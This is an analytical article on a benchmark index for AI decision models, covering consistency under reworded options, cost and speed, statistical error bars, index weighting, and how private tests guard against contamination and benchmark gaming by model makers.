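Consistent refusal is somewhat useful because the user's software then treats the question the same way every time, but it shows little about how the model behaves when it has to choose. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, using ten decision models, including Mammoth, Elephant, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. For a question with K options, they tried K different orders so that every option appeared once in every position. They then compared each model's average accuracy with its worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions it got right in all the orders.

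On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy this way. Mammoth, the most robust of the ten overall, lost only about three points less than d3-nano, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Mammoth's 99% on AA-Symmetry is therefore a poor guide to how it handles questions without an "I don't know" option.

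### What version 1.1 changed

The leaderboard describes AA-Symmetry v1.1 as a check that a model's decision stays consistent when the options are "moved or reworded" or the question is negated. The launch announcement mentioned swapped labels instead of reworded options. The difference may reflect a new kind of variation or only a new description.

Le Fil IA's *Baseten lance Bison-1 et Groundhog-1* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents, lists the results from about 20 November. Base Labs' new model, Bison 31B, led v1.1 with 89. Mammoth was on the same leaderboard, so its score must have fallen from 96 to 89 or lower. Mammoth's index score fell from 72 to 71, which is consistent with this, because losing seven points on this test lowers the index by about one point. If nothing else changed, the rounding of those two index scores limits the fall on this test to about 13 points,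 so Mammoth scored between 83 and 89 on v1.1.

So the revision lowered the score of the model that had gained most from declining by at least seven points. Artificial Analysis may have reduced the reward for declining, or it may have written harder variations. The first explanation is plausible, but the problem doesn't seem fully solved. The definition of the Symmetry Score on the version 2.1 leaderboard has no exception for "I don't know". Unless Artificial Analysis removed that option from the questions, a model that confidently declines every form of a question still gets full marks.

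Snap's score on v1.1 rose from 81 to 92 in December, after an update that also made it decline far more of the exam questions in HLE-MultiChoice. The update may have made its other answers more consistent too, and we can't tell from the published figures how much each change contributed to the higher score.

One remedy would be to give credit for a question only if the model answers every version correctly, as Liu and colleagues do. A model that always declined would then get 0. *SecJev* (2026), which describes a family of decision models for computer security, reports a similar "both-correct" score to separate decisions that stay correct after a rewording from those that stay wrong. But such a score mixes consistency with accuracy, which the other five tests already measure.

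### Snap 1.3's 69% consistency

Snap 1.3 had the highest score on v1.1 in early December, 92, followed by Bison 31B with 89. Artificial Analysis says Snap 1.3 "increases consistency to 69% of questions, up from 53%". The 69% cannot be the share of questions on which its answer stays the same. Every question with a changed answer scores 0 and no question scores more than 1, so a model that scores 92 must have kept its answer on at least about 92% of the questions.

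The 69% probably counts the questions on which both the choice and the confidence stayed the same, perhaps within a small tolerance, because the sentence before it explains that neither should change. If so, the other 31% of questions scored about 0.74 on average. A yes/no question gets that score when the answer stays the same but the confidence moves by 13 percentage points. The 69% is therefore not comparable with Clef's 67% at launch, which counts unchanged answers regardless of confidence.

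### Why the order of the options matters

Many decision models are adapted from language models, which process text from left to right. Hume explains that under this design, known as causal attention, each position in the text can draw only on what comes before it. If "billing" is the first team on the list, the model represents it without any information about the other teams, whereas if it comes last, its representation can reflect all of them. Reordering the list can therefore change the probabilities.

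Models can also learn to prefer certain positions, for instance if the right answer was often first in their training data. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by training a small model on data in which right answers were spread evenly over all positions. Reshuffling the options on every pass through the data made little further difference, so better-balanced data alone doesn't remove the effect.

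Worst-case accuracy falls further when a model has more options to choose from. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options, but 44.2% with all 151 options of CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. Errors also build up when a model makes several decisions in a row. On website navigation tasks, Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success rate after one step and 53.8% after five.

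The most obvious remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities, but each order needs another pass through the model. Liu and colleagues got better results for the compute with tree attention, which needs only one pass. It blocks each option from drawing on the others, so each branches off separately from the shared question and its position can't matter. A model trained with tree attention was as accurate on average as the ordinary version. Adding tree attention to a model that was already trained lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

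*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that Clef's released code sorts the options before the model reads them, so shuffling the list doesn't change the result. If Artificial Analysis tested Clef with the same code, most of the changed answers behind its 67% must have come from label swaps and negations. Sorting doesn't remove any preference the model has for certain positions. If the code sorts by name, renaming "billing" to "payments" could move it down the list and change its probability.

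Reading each option separately can make a model less accurate as the list of options grows. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) measures how the odds between two options change when a third is added. The odds hardly moved for Kev-4B, which the paper describes as scoring each option independently. They typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 for Jev, and by a factor of two to three for a language model that read the options as part of its prompt. But as the list grew, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 75% to 58% in one comparison, while Jev's fell only from 73% to 63%. An independent scorer gives every added option its own share of the probability, even when a comparison with the others would rule it out. Adding an option is a common change, for example when a company creates a new team, but it isn't among the variations that Artificial Analysis lists for AA-Symmetry.

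### How often a single rewording changes the answer

Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, renaming or reordering the options changed 2–8% of the classifications by Jev, Clef and Kev-27B. *SecJev* found that its models gave the same answer in 97.4–98.8% of cases after a reordering and in 95.4–98.4% after a paraphrase. *DecisionPivot* (2026) tested four models, including Kev-27B and Perplexity's Decider. Paraphrasing the question changed 1.5–4.7% of their answers, and replacing descriptive options with bare labels such as "Yes" changed 1.7–6.3%.

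These results are compatible with the large losses that Liu and colleagues report, because a worst-case measure gives a model many chances to fail. If each variation changes the answer 3% of the time, independently of the others, a model keeps its answer across 3.7 variations on about 89% of questions, which is close to the AA-Symmetry results for Drex Max and GLiDE. On the same assumption, Clef's 67% would mean that about one variation in ten changes the answer. A company that always asks its question in the same form would never notice most of these changes, but its results would still depend on whether it had picked a good form.

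Many of the answers that change are also low-confidence ones that software would route elsewhere anyway. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had Jev choose the better of two responses, then reversed their order. On one dataset the verdict changed for 8.5% of pairs, mostly where Jev's confidence was below the paper's threshold of 0.9. The Symmetry Score gives a question 0 if the answer changes, however unsure the model was.

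Jev's probabilities vary a little even when a user sends an identical request twice, so some of the movement is not caused by the rewording. The study of irrelevant alternatives puts the typical difference at about 0.1 in log-odds, or 1.6 percentage points at a confidence of 0.8. On a yes/no question, that alone would lower the Symmetry Score by about 0.03.

### Negated questions

A model's probabilities of "yes" to a yes/no question and to its negation should add up to 1, which allows an exact check of consistency. *TypedBench* (2026) applied this check to Jev by asking, for each of 500 support tickets, whether the customer was angry and then whether the customer was "calm, i.e. NOT expressing anger or hostility". The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.015 on average, and Jev answered essentially every question correctly in both forms.

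The result was different for phishing emails. When the negated question was whether the email was "legitimate, i.e. NOT a phishing or social-engineering attack", the average gap was 0.10 and accuracy stayed at 99%. When it was "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?", the gap grew to 0.23 and accuracy fell to 76%.

The rewording itself may account for part of Jev's drop. An email can be free of phishing and still come from a stranger with a dubious offer, so a careful person might also hesitate to call it safe. A rewording test depends on its versions meaning the same thing. If they don't, a model can lose points for responding to a slight difference in meaning. Reordering the options doesn't change the meaning, as long as they have no natural order. Separate AA-Symmetry scores for reordering, labels and negation would therefore help. Reordering matters most to users who build lists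 of options automatically, and negation to those who write yes/no questions by hand.

A model's decision can also change when the material it judges is presented in a different form. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* rewrote tables in six to ten ways that kept all their information. Depending on the task, between 18% and 34% of the decisions by Jev, Clef and Kev-27B changed under at least one rewrite. AA-Symmetry's listed variations don't change the material, so a high score on it doesn't guarantee that a model will make the same decision about an invoice when the supplier changes its layout.

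## Which models lead, and at what cost and speed?

When version 2 launched on 8 November, two language models led the index. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) scored 77, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (Max) scored 76. The best decision models scored 73, but one of them, Drex Max v1.1, cost a fifteenth as much per task as Luna and took about a fortieth of the time.

The table lists the results that Artificial Analysis states in the text of its announcement. A dash means that the text gives no figure.

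| Model | Maker | Score | Cost per 1M Tasks | Time per Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max), language model | Anthropic | 77 | $6,240 | 32.65 s |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max), language model | OpenAI | 76 | $1,530 | 11.34 s |
| Drex Max v1.1 | Nace AI | 73 | $102 | 0.275 s |
| GLiDE v1.2 | Fastino Labs | 73 | $780 | – |
| Mammoth 27B | Base Labs | 72 | – | about 0.096 s |
| Clef | Cloudflare | under 72 | $859 | – |
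| Decider Flash v1.2 | Perplexity | under 72 | $196 | – |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | under 72 | $68 | – |
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | Celeris | under 72 | $14 | 0.056 s |
| Jev 1.14 | TypeSafe | under 72 | – | 0.092 s |
| Elephant 9B | Base Labs | under 72 | – | 0.070 s |

Mammoth's time is calculated from the statement that it is 118 times faster than Luna. The "under 72" entries are inferred from the statement that only three decision models scored within a point of the top.

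The announcement credits Mammoth to Baseten in one place and to Base Labs in another, and both are correct. Baseten runs AI models on its servers for other businesses. Base Labs is its in-house research group, which trains its decision models, according to *Baseten, 입력 1M 토큰당 $0.01인 2B 결정 모델 joey-1 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. Baseten calls Mammoth 27B "mammoth-1" and Bison 31B "bison-1", while the names Artificial Analysis uses include the number of parameters in billions.

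### Four new leaders in a month

Drex Max held first place among decision models for about a week. Le Fil IA's *Liquid AI lance d1.2 et d1.2-ultra, des modèles de décision omnimodaux* (2026) reports that Liquid AI's d1.2-ultra then took the lead on version 2.1 of the index with a score of 75, ahead of Drex Max v1.1, GLiDE v1.2 and Snap 1.2, which all scored 73. Three more models have led since.

| Decision model | Maker | In first place from | Score on v2.1 | Cost per 1M Tasks | Time per Task |
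|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1.2-ultra | Liquid AI | 16 November | 74.85 | – | – |
| Bison 31B | Base Labs | 20 November | 75.88 | $345 | 0.154 s |
| d1.3-ultra | Liquid AI | 27 November | 76.43 | $133 | 0.191 s |
| Snap 1.3 | Subquadratic | by 7 December | 77 | $137 | – |

The unrounded scores come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Liquid AI發表新模型d1.3-ultra 登頂第三方決策基準測試* (2026). *Liquid AI d1.3-ultra* (Blanco, 2026) gives Bison's cost and the two times. On 7 December, Artificial Analysis listed Snap 1.3 at 77 and both d1.3-ultra and Bison at 76.

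These three models treat uncertain questions differently. Snap 1.3 declines far more of the exam questions than Snap 1.2 did, while 商傳媒 reports that Liquid AI's d1.3-ultra is less likely than d1.2-ultra to decline a knowledge question or hand it to a person. d1.3-ultra scored 66.25 on AA-Omniscience-Decision, up from d1.2-ultra's 60.80, which accounts for about half of its 1.58-point gain on the index. The same report recommends Bison to developers who want a strict gatekeeper, because Base Labs designed it to pass on cases it can't settle.

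Companies can also run Bison on their own machines, while Liquid AI offers d1.3-ultra only through its own service. Base Labs built Bison on Google's Gemma 4 and published the weights (Faisal, 2026, *Baseten Launches Bison-1 and Groundhog-1*). A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside service could therefore still use Bison, but the cost would depend on the hospital's hardware, so the $345 in the table wouldn't apply.

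Many decision models accept the same request format (Lorica, 2026, *What I've learned using decision models*), so a company doesn't have to rebuild its software each time the lead changes. But it does need to recheck its confidence threshold when it switches, because a new model may give the same answers with different confidence. For example, a threshold of 0.9 might send one ticket in ten to a clerk under the old model and one in four under the new one.

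### Have decision models caught up with language models?

Snap 1.3 scores 77 on version 2.1, the same as Haiku on version 2, at about a forty-fifth of the cost. How Haiku and Luna perform on version 2.1 is less clear. The new leaderboard's charts can include language models, but the article on Snap 1.3 compares it only with other decision models.

Haiku and Luna probably still score close to 77 and 76 on version 2.1, so the best decision models have roughly caught up with them on the overall score. Drex Max and GLiDE scored 73 on both versions, which suggests that the revision made little difference to most models. Liquid AI wrote on 16 November that no model scored higher than d1.2-ultra on version 2.1 "at any price", but it probably meant decision models only, since the same post introduces d1.2-ultra as first "among decision models". If the claim included language models, Haiku would have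 fallen from about 77 to below 75, which would mean losing at least 11 points on AA-Symmetry, the only test that appears to have changed.

Haiku passed 92% of the documents in AA-Paperclip and Snap 1.3 passed 69%, so Snap must make up the difference on the other tests. Haiku would still be more useful to an accounts department that needs every field of an invoice to be right, even if the two models have the same index score.

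The comparison also uses Haiku and Luna at "max" effort, their most expensive setting. A language model at high effort usually writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to *Which LLM is worth it*, a website that charts Artificial Analysis's data on language models, the company tests the same model separately at several effort levels, from low to max. At a lower setting, Luna would cost less and answer sooner, but would probably score lower. The results in the announcement's text don't show how decision models compare with language models at low effort, which a buyer considering a decision model for its speed would want to know.

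### Why GLiDE costs eight times as much as Drex Max

Even the expensive models are cheap per task. Drex Max costs about 0.01 cents and Haiku about 0.6 cents. The differences matter to companies that make millions of decisions. Even among decision models, Clef costs 61 times as much as Celeris.

The cost of running a decision model on a task is its price per input token times the number of input tokens the maker charges for, so the token price alone is a poor guide to cost. Fastino's GLiDE is priced only a third higher than Nace AI's Drex Max, but costs nearly eight times as much to run on the index. Artificial Analysis explains that GLiDE handles each question in a separate pass and Fastino charges for the document every time, while Nace AI charges for it once, however many questions come with it.

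Almost all of the difference comes from AA-Paperclip, which asks 15 questions about each document:

- GLiDE uses about 63,000 input tokens per document. At $0.04 per million tokens, a million documents cost $2,520. AA-Paperclip has 30% of the weight, so it contributes $756 of GLiDE's $780.
- Drex Max uses about 9,000 input tokens per document. At $0.03 per million tokens, a million documents cost $270, which contributes $81 of its $102.

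The other five tests add only $24 for GLiDE and $21 for Drex Max.

GLiDE processes the document 15 times, once with each question, but it uses only seven times as many tokens as Drex Max because the questions take up tokens too. If both models count tokens the same way, each GLiDE pass uses 4,200 tokens, while Drex Max uses 9,000 for the document and all 15 questions. Both totals fit a document of about 3,860 tokens and questions of about 340 tokens each, including their options.

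Dividing each model's cost by its token price gives the number of tokens charged for an average task, weighted as in the index:

| Model | Price per 1M input tokens | Charge for the document | Cost per 1M Tasks | Tokens per average task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drex Max v1.1 | $0.03 | once | $102 | 3,400 |
| Decider v1.2 | $0.02 | once | $68 | 3,400 |
| GLiDE v1.2 | $0.04 | with every question | $780 | 19,500 |
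| Decider Flash v1.2 | $0.01 | with every question | $196 | 19,600 |

The two Decider models come from the same company, but the one with half the other's token price costs nearly three times as much to use. Snap 1.3 works out at about 3,400 tokens per task and d1.3-ultra at about 3,200, so their makers presumably charge for the document only once.

The announcement names only GLiDE and Decider Flash as charging for every question. If Clef and Celeris also use about 3,400 tokens per task, their costs imply prices of about 25 cents and 0.4 cents per million tokens, respectively.

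The billing method matters more when a company asks more questions about each text. A company that asks only whether an email is spam pays for the email once with either method, so GLiDE would cost it a third more than Drex Max. With 15 questions about an invoice, GLiDE would cost about nine times as much as Drex Max. Because the index's average depends heavily on AA-Paperclip, buyers can estimate their costs better from their own texts and questions.

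Language models cost more partly because of their output tokens, which Artificial Analysis includes in the cost. At Max effort, the output can include a lot of reasoning, even if the final answer is a single word.

### Milliseconds and minutes

Drex Max takes 275 milliseconds per task, Luna takes 11 seconds, and Haiku takes more than half a minute. If a coding agent had to wait for a safety check before each of 50 commands, the checks would take 14 seconds in total with Drex Max, nine and a half minutes with Luna, and 27 minutes with Haiku. The last two delays would be too long for routine commands.

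The difference in speed matters much less when nobody is waiting. A company that sorts last year's complaints overnight can send thousands of requests at once, so a task that takes 11 seconds doesn't have to hold up the others. The cost and quality of the answers then matter more.

Small differences in speed among decision models rarely matter. A user would not notice Bison's lead of 37 milliseconds over d1.3-ultra on a single decision, and the lead would add up to about one second only after 27 decisions in a row. Blanco suggests that it could still be significant in an interactive product with strict time limits. Network delays can easily be larger. Jevals recorded 0.45 seconds for Jev on the short support ticket in September, about five times the average that Artificial Analysis measured for Jev 1.14 across the index.

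### The Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier for score and cost if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *Which LLM is worth it* describes how to find the frontier by sorting the models from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that scores higher than every cheaper model.

At launch, this procedure kept five models. Celeris qualified because it was the cheapest, and Decider v1.2, Drex Max, Luna and Haiku because each scored higher than every cheaper model. The procedure excluded GLiDE because Drex Max cost $678 less and scored slightly higher, and Clef because it cost even more than GLiDE and scored lower. Mammoth scored 72, higher than Decider, but Artificial Analysis does not list it on the frontier, so it must have cost more than Drex Max.

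A model on the frontier isn't necessarily a good buy. The cheapest model is always on the frontier, even if it is barely better than guessing. Near the top, extra points become very expensive. Luna scores three points higher than Drex Max but costs $1,428 more per million tasks, or $476 per point. Haiku scores one point higher than Luna and costs another $4,710 per million tasks.

By December, Bison had dropped off the frontier because d1.3-ultra scores higher on version 2.1 and costs 61% less. Snap 1.3 costs $4 more than d1.3-ultra but scores slightly higher, so both are on the frontier. If Luna still scores 76, it has dropped off too, because Snap 1.3 scores higher at an eleventh of the cost. Haiku would stay only if its unrounded score is higher than Snap's.

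This frontier does not account for speed. Mammoth scored one point lower than Drex Max but is nearly three times as fast, so a company that needs quick answers could reasonably choose it despite its higher cost.

### Sending only the uncertain tasks to Luna

A company can also combine a cheap model with an expensive one. Suppose it sends every task to Drex Max, accepts the answers above its confidence threshold, and sends the other 30% to Luna. For a million tasks, this costs

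$102 + 0.30 × $1,530 = $561

which is 63% less than sending everything to Luna. The 30% is a realistic share, close to what paddo's program left for people to review. The average time would be 3.7 seconds, but no task would take that long or that short a time. Seven in ten would finish in 0.275 seconds and the rest in about 11.6.

Most of the $561 goes to Luna, so the share of tasks that the first model passes to Luna matters more than the first model's price. Each extra percentage point adds $15.30. Replacing Drex Max with Celeris would save $88, but the company would lose that saving if Celeris passed 36% of the tasks to Luna instead of 30%. Using Drex Max with Luna is cheaper than using Luna alone unless Drex Max passes on more than 93% of the tasks.

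Both models can also be decision models. Baseten proposes this in *Baseten, 입력 1M 토큰당 $0.01인 2B 결정 모델 joey-1 공개*, with joey-1 handling repetitive sorting first and passing only low-confidence cases to a larger model. Joey-1 has two billion parameters and costs $0.01 per million input tokens. Baseten gives its typical response time for a 2,000-token request as 20 milliseconds, compared with 49 for Elephant.

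The $561 total is based on the cost of an average task, but the tasks Luna receives may well cost more. Documents use more tokens than short questions and are more likely to fall below the threshold, because one doubtful answer in 15 can be enough. Hard questions may also lead Luna to write more reasoning. If the tasks it receives cost twice the average, the total rises to $1,020.

The calculation also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. On AA-Paperclip, Drex Max passes 63% of documents and Luna passes 86%. If Drex Max sent a random 30% of the documents to Luna, and Luna passed its usual 86% of them, the combination would pass 70%. If Drex Max had failed every document it sent, the combination would pass 89%, which is better than Luna alone. The actual pass rate depends on how well Drex Max's confidence identifies its mistakes and how well Luna handles the documents that are difficult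 for Drex Max. Luna would probably pass fewer than 86% of those, because some documents, such as faded receipts, are hard for both models.

The largest omission is the cost of people and mistakes. If correcting a wrong answer costs the company 10 cents, the savings from using Luna alone would make up for its extra $969 per million tasks if it made 9,690 fewer mistakes than the combination, a difference of about one percentage point in accuracy. If a clerk still has to handle 1% of all tasks, at 50 cents each, that work costs $5,000, about nine times as much as both models together.

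## How much do small gaps and private tests matter?

On 7 December the three leading decision models were about a point apart, as were the three leaders when version 2 launched. A gap that small could come from the choice of test questions, the index's weights, or a maker's knowledge of what the tests contain.

### 63% and 62% of 1,500 documents

Drex Max v1.1 passed 63% of the documents in AA-Paperclip and GLiDE v1.2 passed 62%. Another 1,500 documents of the same kinds would have given slightly different figures. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For Drex Max it is

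√(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,500) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 61% to 65%, so GLiDE's result is well inside it.

Comparing a score with another model's interval wastes information, though, because both models read the same documents. A document that both pass, or both fail, can't show which model is better. A paired comparison counts only the documents on which they differ. If Drex Max passed 945 documents and GLiDE 930, the lead is 15 documents, and these two invented breakdowns would both produce it:

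| Documents | Models often differ | Models rarely differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 780 | 910 |
| Only Drex Max passes | 165 | 35 |
| Only GLiDE passes | 150 | 20 |
| Neither passes | 405 | 535 |
| Standard error of the 15-document lead | 18 | 7 |

In the first case, the lead is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. In the second, it is twice the standard error, the usual minimum for calling a difference real.

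The text of the launch announcement has no such breakdown, but Wang (2025) provides a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The paper compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as that of one model's score. If decision models behave similarly, a gap on AA-Paperclip needs to be about 2.4 points to be meaningful. Drex Max and GLiDE would then be tied, but Drex Max's eight-point lead over Decider v1.2 would be real.

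*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the extra precision from pairing "free" because it needs no new questions. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points, compared with about 8 for a paired one. Averaging many attempts at each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Averaging repeated runs helps with a language model because it may answer the same question differently each time. A decision model's probabilities barely change between identical requests, so running it again adds little. The uncertainty in its score comes almost entirely from which questions are in the test, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

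### Eight questions are worth a point

AA-Symmetry launched with only 120 base questions. Drex Max kept its answer across all forms of a question for 91% of them, and GLiDE did so for 88%, a difference of three or four questions. The standard error of Drex Max's figure is 2.6 percentage points.

The test's 440 variations don't make it much more precise. A model that gets one form of a question wrong will often get the others wrong too, so treating the variations as 440 separate pieces of evidence would make the standard error look about half its real size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

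Each AA-Symmetry question can add 0.125 points to the index, so a model loses one point if it changes its answer to eight questions on which it would otherwise have had full marks. On AA-Paperclip, moving the index by one point would take about 80 documents for a model with a typical confidence of 0.63.

We can estimate the standard error of the whole index from the standard errors of its six tests. The estimates below use Drex Max's results where available, and otherwise assume plausible accuracies and confidences. They also assume 1,000 questions each for EvalSafe-O*NET-AA and AA-Omniscience-Decision, because Artificial Analysis does not give their sizes in the announcement.

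| Test | Questions | Standard error of the test score | Weight | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Symmetry | 120 | 2.5 | 15% | 0.38 |
| AA-Paperclip | 1,500 | 0.8 | 30% | 0.24 |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | 1,000 (assumed) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.15 |
| HLE-MultiChoice | about 500 | 0.9 | 15% | 0.14 |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 1,000 (assumed) | 0.8 | 15% | 0.12 |
| When2Call | 3,652 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.06 |

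AA-Paperclip's error is 0.8 here instead of 1.2 because the Decision Score changes by less than 100 points when an answer goes from wrong to right. The change is 100 times the confidence, or 63 points at a confidence of 0.63.

Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the index an error of about 0.5 points. More than half of the variance comes from AA-Symmetry, although AA-Paperclip has twice its weight. With 480 base questions instead of 120, AA-Symmetry's error would halve, and the index's error would fall to about 0.4 points.

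By Wang's rule, two models then need to be about one point apart on the index, or about 1.4 points without pairing, for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Most changes of leader since mid-November were by less than this. Bison 31B passed d1.2-ultra by 1.03 points, which is borderline, and d1.3-ultra passed Bison by 0.55. Snap 1.3 leads d1.3-ultra by between 0.1 and 1.1 points, a range because Artificial Analysis gives Snap's score only as a whole number, 77. But the rise from 73 to 77 in a month is far too large to be chance.

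### Does Artificial Analysis publish error bars?

Artificial Analysis gives no confidence intervals in the text of its launch announcement or its December article on Snap 1.3, though it calls Snap's lead marginal. It does show 95% intervals on its leaderboards for image and video generators, which rank models by people's votes. Epoch AI, a research group, plots one standard error on each side of the scores for benchmarks it runs itself.

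What an interval tells readers depends on how it was calculated. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains that the company repeats each test often enough to keep the intervals tight, and one of that index's tests asks 25 questions 25 times each. Repetition measures how much a model's replies vary on those 25 questions, but not how the model would do on 25 others. If Artificial Analysis ran a decision model many times on AA-Symmetry and calculated an interval from the spread of the results, the interval would be tiny and miss nearly all the uncertainty.

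Wang also points out that one error bar per model doesn't suit every comparison on a leaderboard, because similar models may differ on fewer questions than dissimilar ones. A table of score differences between neighbouring models, each with its own standard error, would be more useful, and Artificial Analysis could publish one without revealing any private questions.

Error bars also don't account for differences between the test documents and a company's own. In *Introducing BenchBench*, Reducto ran eight parsers, programs that turn document pages into structured text, on 12 public benchmarks before and after tilting the pages by 2 to 4 degrees, as a phone photo might. The typical score fell by only 2.2%, but first place changed on six of the 12 benchmarks. Reducto sells one of the parsers, and under the judging method it developed and prefers, first place changed on only two. Even so, a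 buyer with crumpled receipts shouldn't rely on a one-point lead measured on other companies' documents.

### A different choice of weights

More test questions would not settle how much each test should count. Moving weight from one test to another changes the gap between two models' index scores by the weight moved times the difference between their gaps on the two tests. If one model leads another by 8 points on AA-Symmetry and trails it by 5 on AA-Omniscience-Decision, moving five percentage points of weight from the first test to the second lowers its index score relative to the other's by 0.65 points.

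Snap 1.3 may rank first because of such a choice. It scored 92 on AA-Symmetry and no other model scored above 89, so that test adds at least 0.45 points to its lead over d1.3-ultra. If Snap's unrounded index score is below about 76.9, d1.3-ultra is ahead on the other five tests combined. A user who always asks questions in the same form, and so cares little about symmetry, could reasonably rank d1.3-ultra first.

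The weights of 30%, 15% and 10% reflect a judgement about what users need, and other weights would be as defensible. The leaderboard has a separate score for each test, so readers can apply their own weights. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026), the results page of a rival test, has a control for changing the weights. A lead that holds under every sensible set of weights is more informative than one that depends on a particular set.

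### What private questions prevent

Artificial Analysis builds 45% of the index on private datasets, which matches the combined weights of AA-Paperclip (30%) and AA-Omniscience-Decision (15%). AA-Symmetry can't be part of that 45%, since adding its 15% would bring the total to 60%. In version 1, only AA-Omniscience-Decision was private, at 25%.

Private questions protect mainly against contamination, where a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence of this in base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a question from a public test, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some went on to write other questions from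 the same test, word for word, with the correct answers.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems, including a typo in one of them, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those problems anyway, but that doesn't easily explain why it lost about 15 points more than DeepSeek's model.

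Makers of decision models can inherit this problem without knowing it, because many start from someone else's language model. For example, Base Labs built Bison on Google's Gemma 4. If the starting model has memorised a public test such as When2Call, the decision model may keep some of those answers. This can't happen with questions that have never been online.

A private test can also expose contamination in a public one. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, cites a case in which researchers wrote a private version of a well-known arithmetic test and several families of models did up to 13% worse on it. NitiBench+ has closely matched published and hidden parts. Thirteen models' scores on the two parts differed by at most 0.16 points, so a new model that does much better on the published part has probably trained on it.

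### What they don't prevent

A maker can tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. Artificial Analysis has described the kinds of documents and questions in AA-Paperclip, so anyone could generate 100,000 similar documents and train on them. The resulting model may be better at reading invoices, which is what customers want, or better only at the kinds of questions in AA-Paperclip.

The second outcome is common in programming tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave two language models 89 familiar programming tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, but drops this large suggest that part of the original scores came from familiarity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that training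 on examples chosen to resemble a test has effects similar to memorising it, and links the practice to the use of benchmark scores in marketing.

Repeated submissions are another way around secrecy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

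Publishing only the best of several variants' scores raises the published score even if no variant is better than the others. If ten equally good variants of a decision model had independent errors of 0.5 points on the index, the best score would on average be about 0.8 points too high. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still decide first place.

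*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an online contest that showed entrants their scores on one set of questions but based the final ranking on a hidden set. Among the author's key submissions, the one with the best visible score (0.856) was one of the worst on the hidden set (0.832). The submission that did best on the hidden set (0.860) had a roughly average visible score.

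Artificial Analysis evidently tests some decision models before their release. Liquid AI included d1.2-ultra's index score in its release post, and only Artificial Analysis can run the private tests. Artificial Analysis's launch announcement includes no limit on how many unreleased versions a maker may submit and no rule that every result must be published. The absence of these rules is not evidence that anyone has abused the process. Subquadratic's three versions of Snap scored 68, 73 and 77, and differences of four or five points are too large to be luck.

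The third gap exists because many of these models are available only through their makers' servers, so Artificial Analysis has to send the private documents and questions to the company it is testing. That company could record them. It wouldn't receive the answers, but it could generate them with Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max), which passes 92% of the documents and, at its average cost per task in the index, could label all 1,500 for about $10. Long documents would cost more, though still very little. The company could then train its model's next version on the labeled documents.

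Nobody has shown that a maker has done this. Contracts that forbid keeping test data would help, as would replacing some of the documents regularly. Artificial Analysis can avoid the risk entirely for models with public weights, such as Bison, by running them on its own computers.

### The 60% in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis has moved toward private tests faster in its ranking of language models. Private, held-out tests made up 20% of the Intelligence Index until September, when an update raised their share to 40%. The company said the change "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations". Artificial Analysis (2026) put the share at 60% in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, published on 27 October.

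The 60% is a slightly looser measure than the Decision Index's 45% because it also includes tests that keep only their answers secret. Those tests are less protected, since a model maker who has the questions can work out the answers and train on them. Public tests still make up a large part of the score in both indexes, up to 55% in the Decision Index. They include HLE-MultiChoice, whose questions and answers have been public since 2025.

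### Who checks the answer key?

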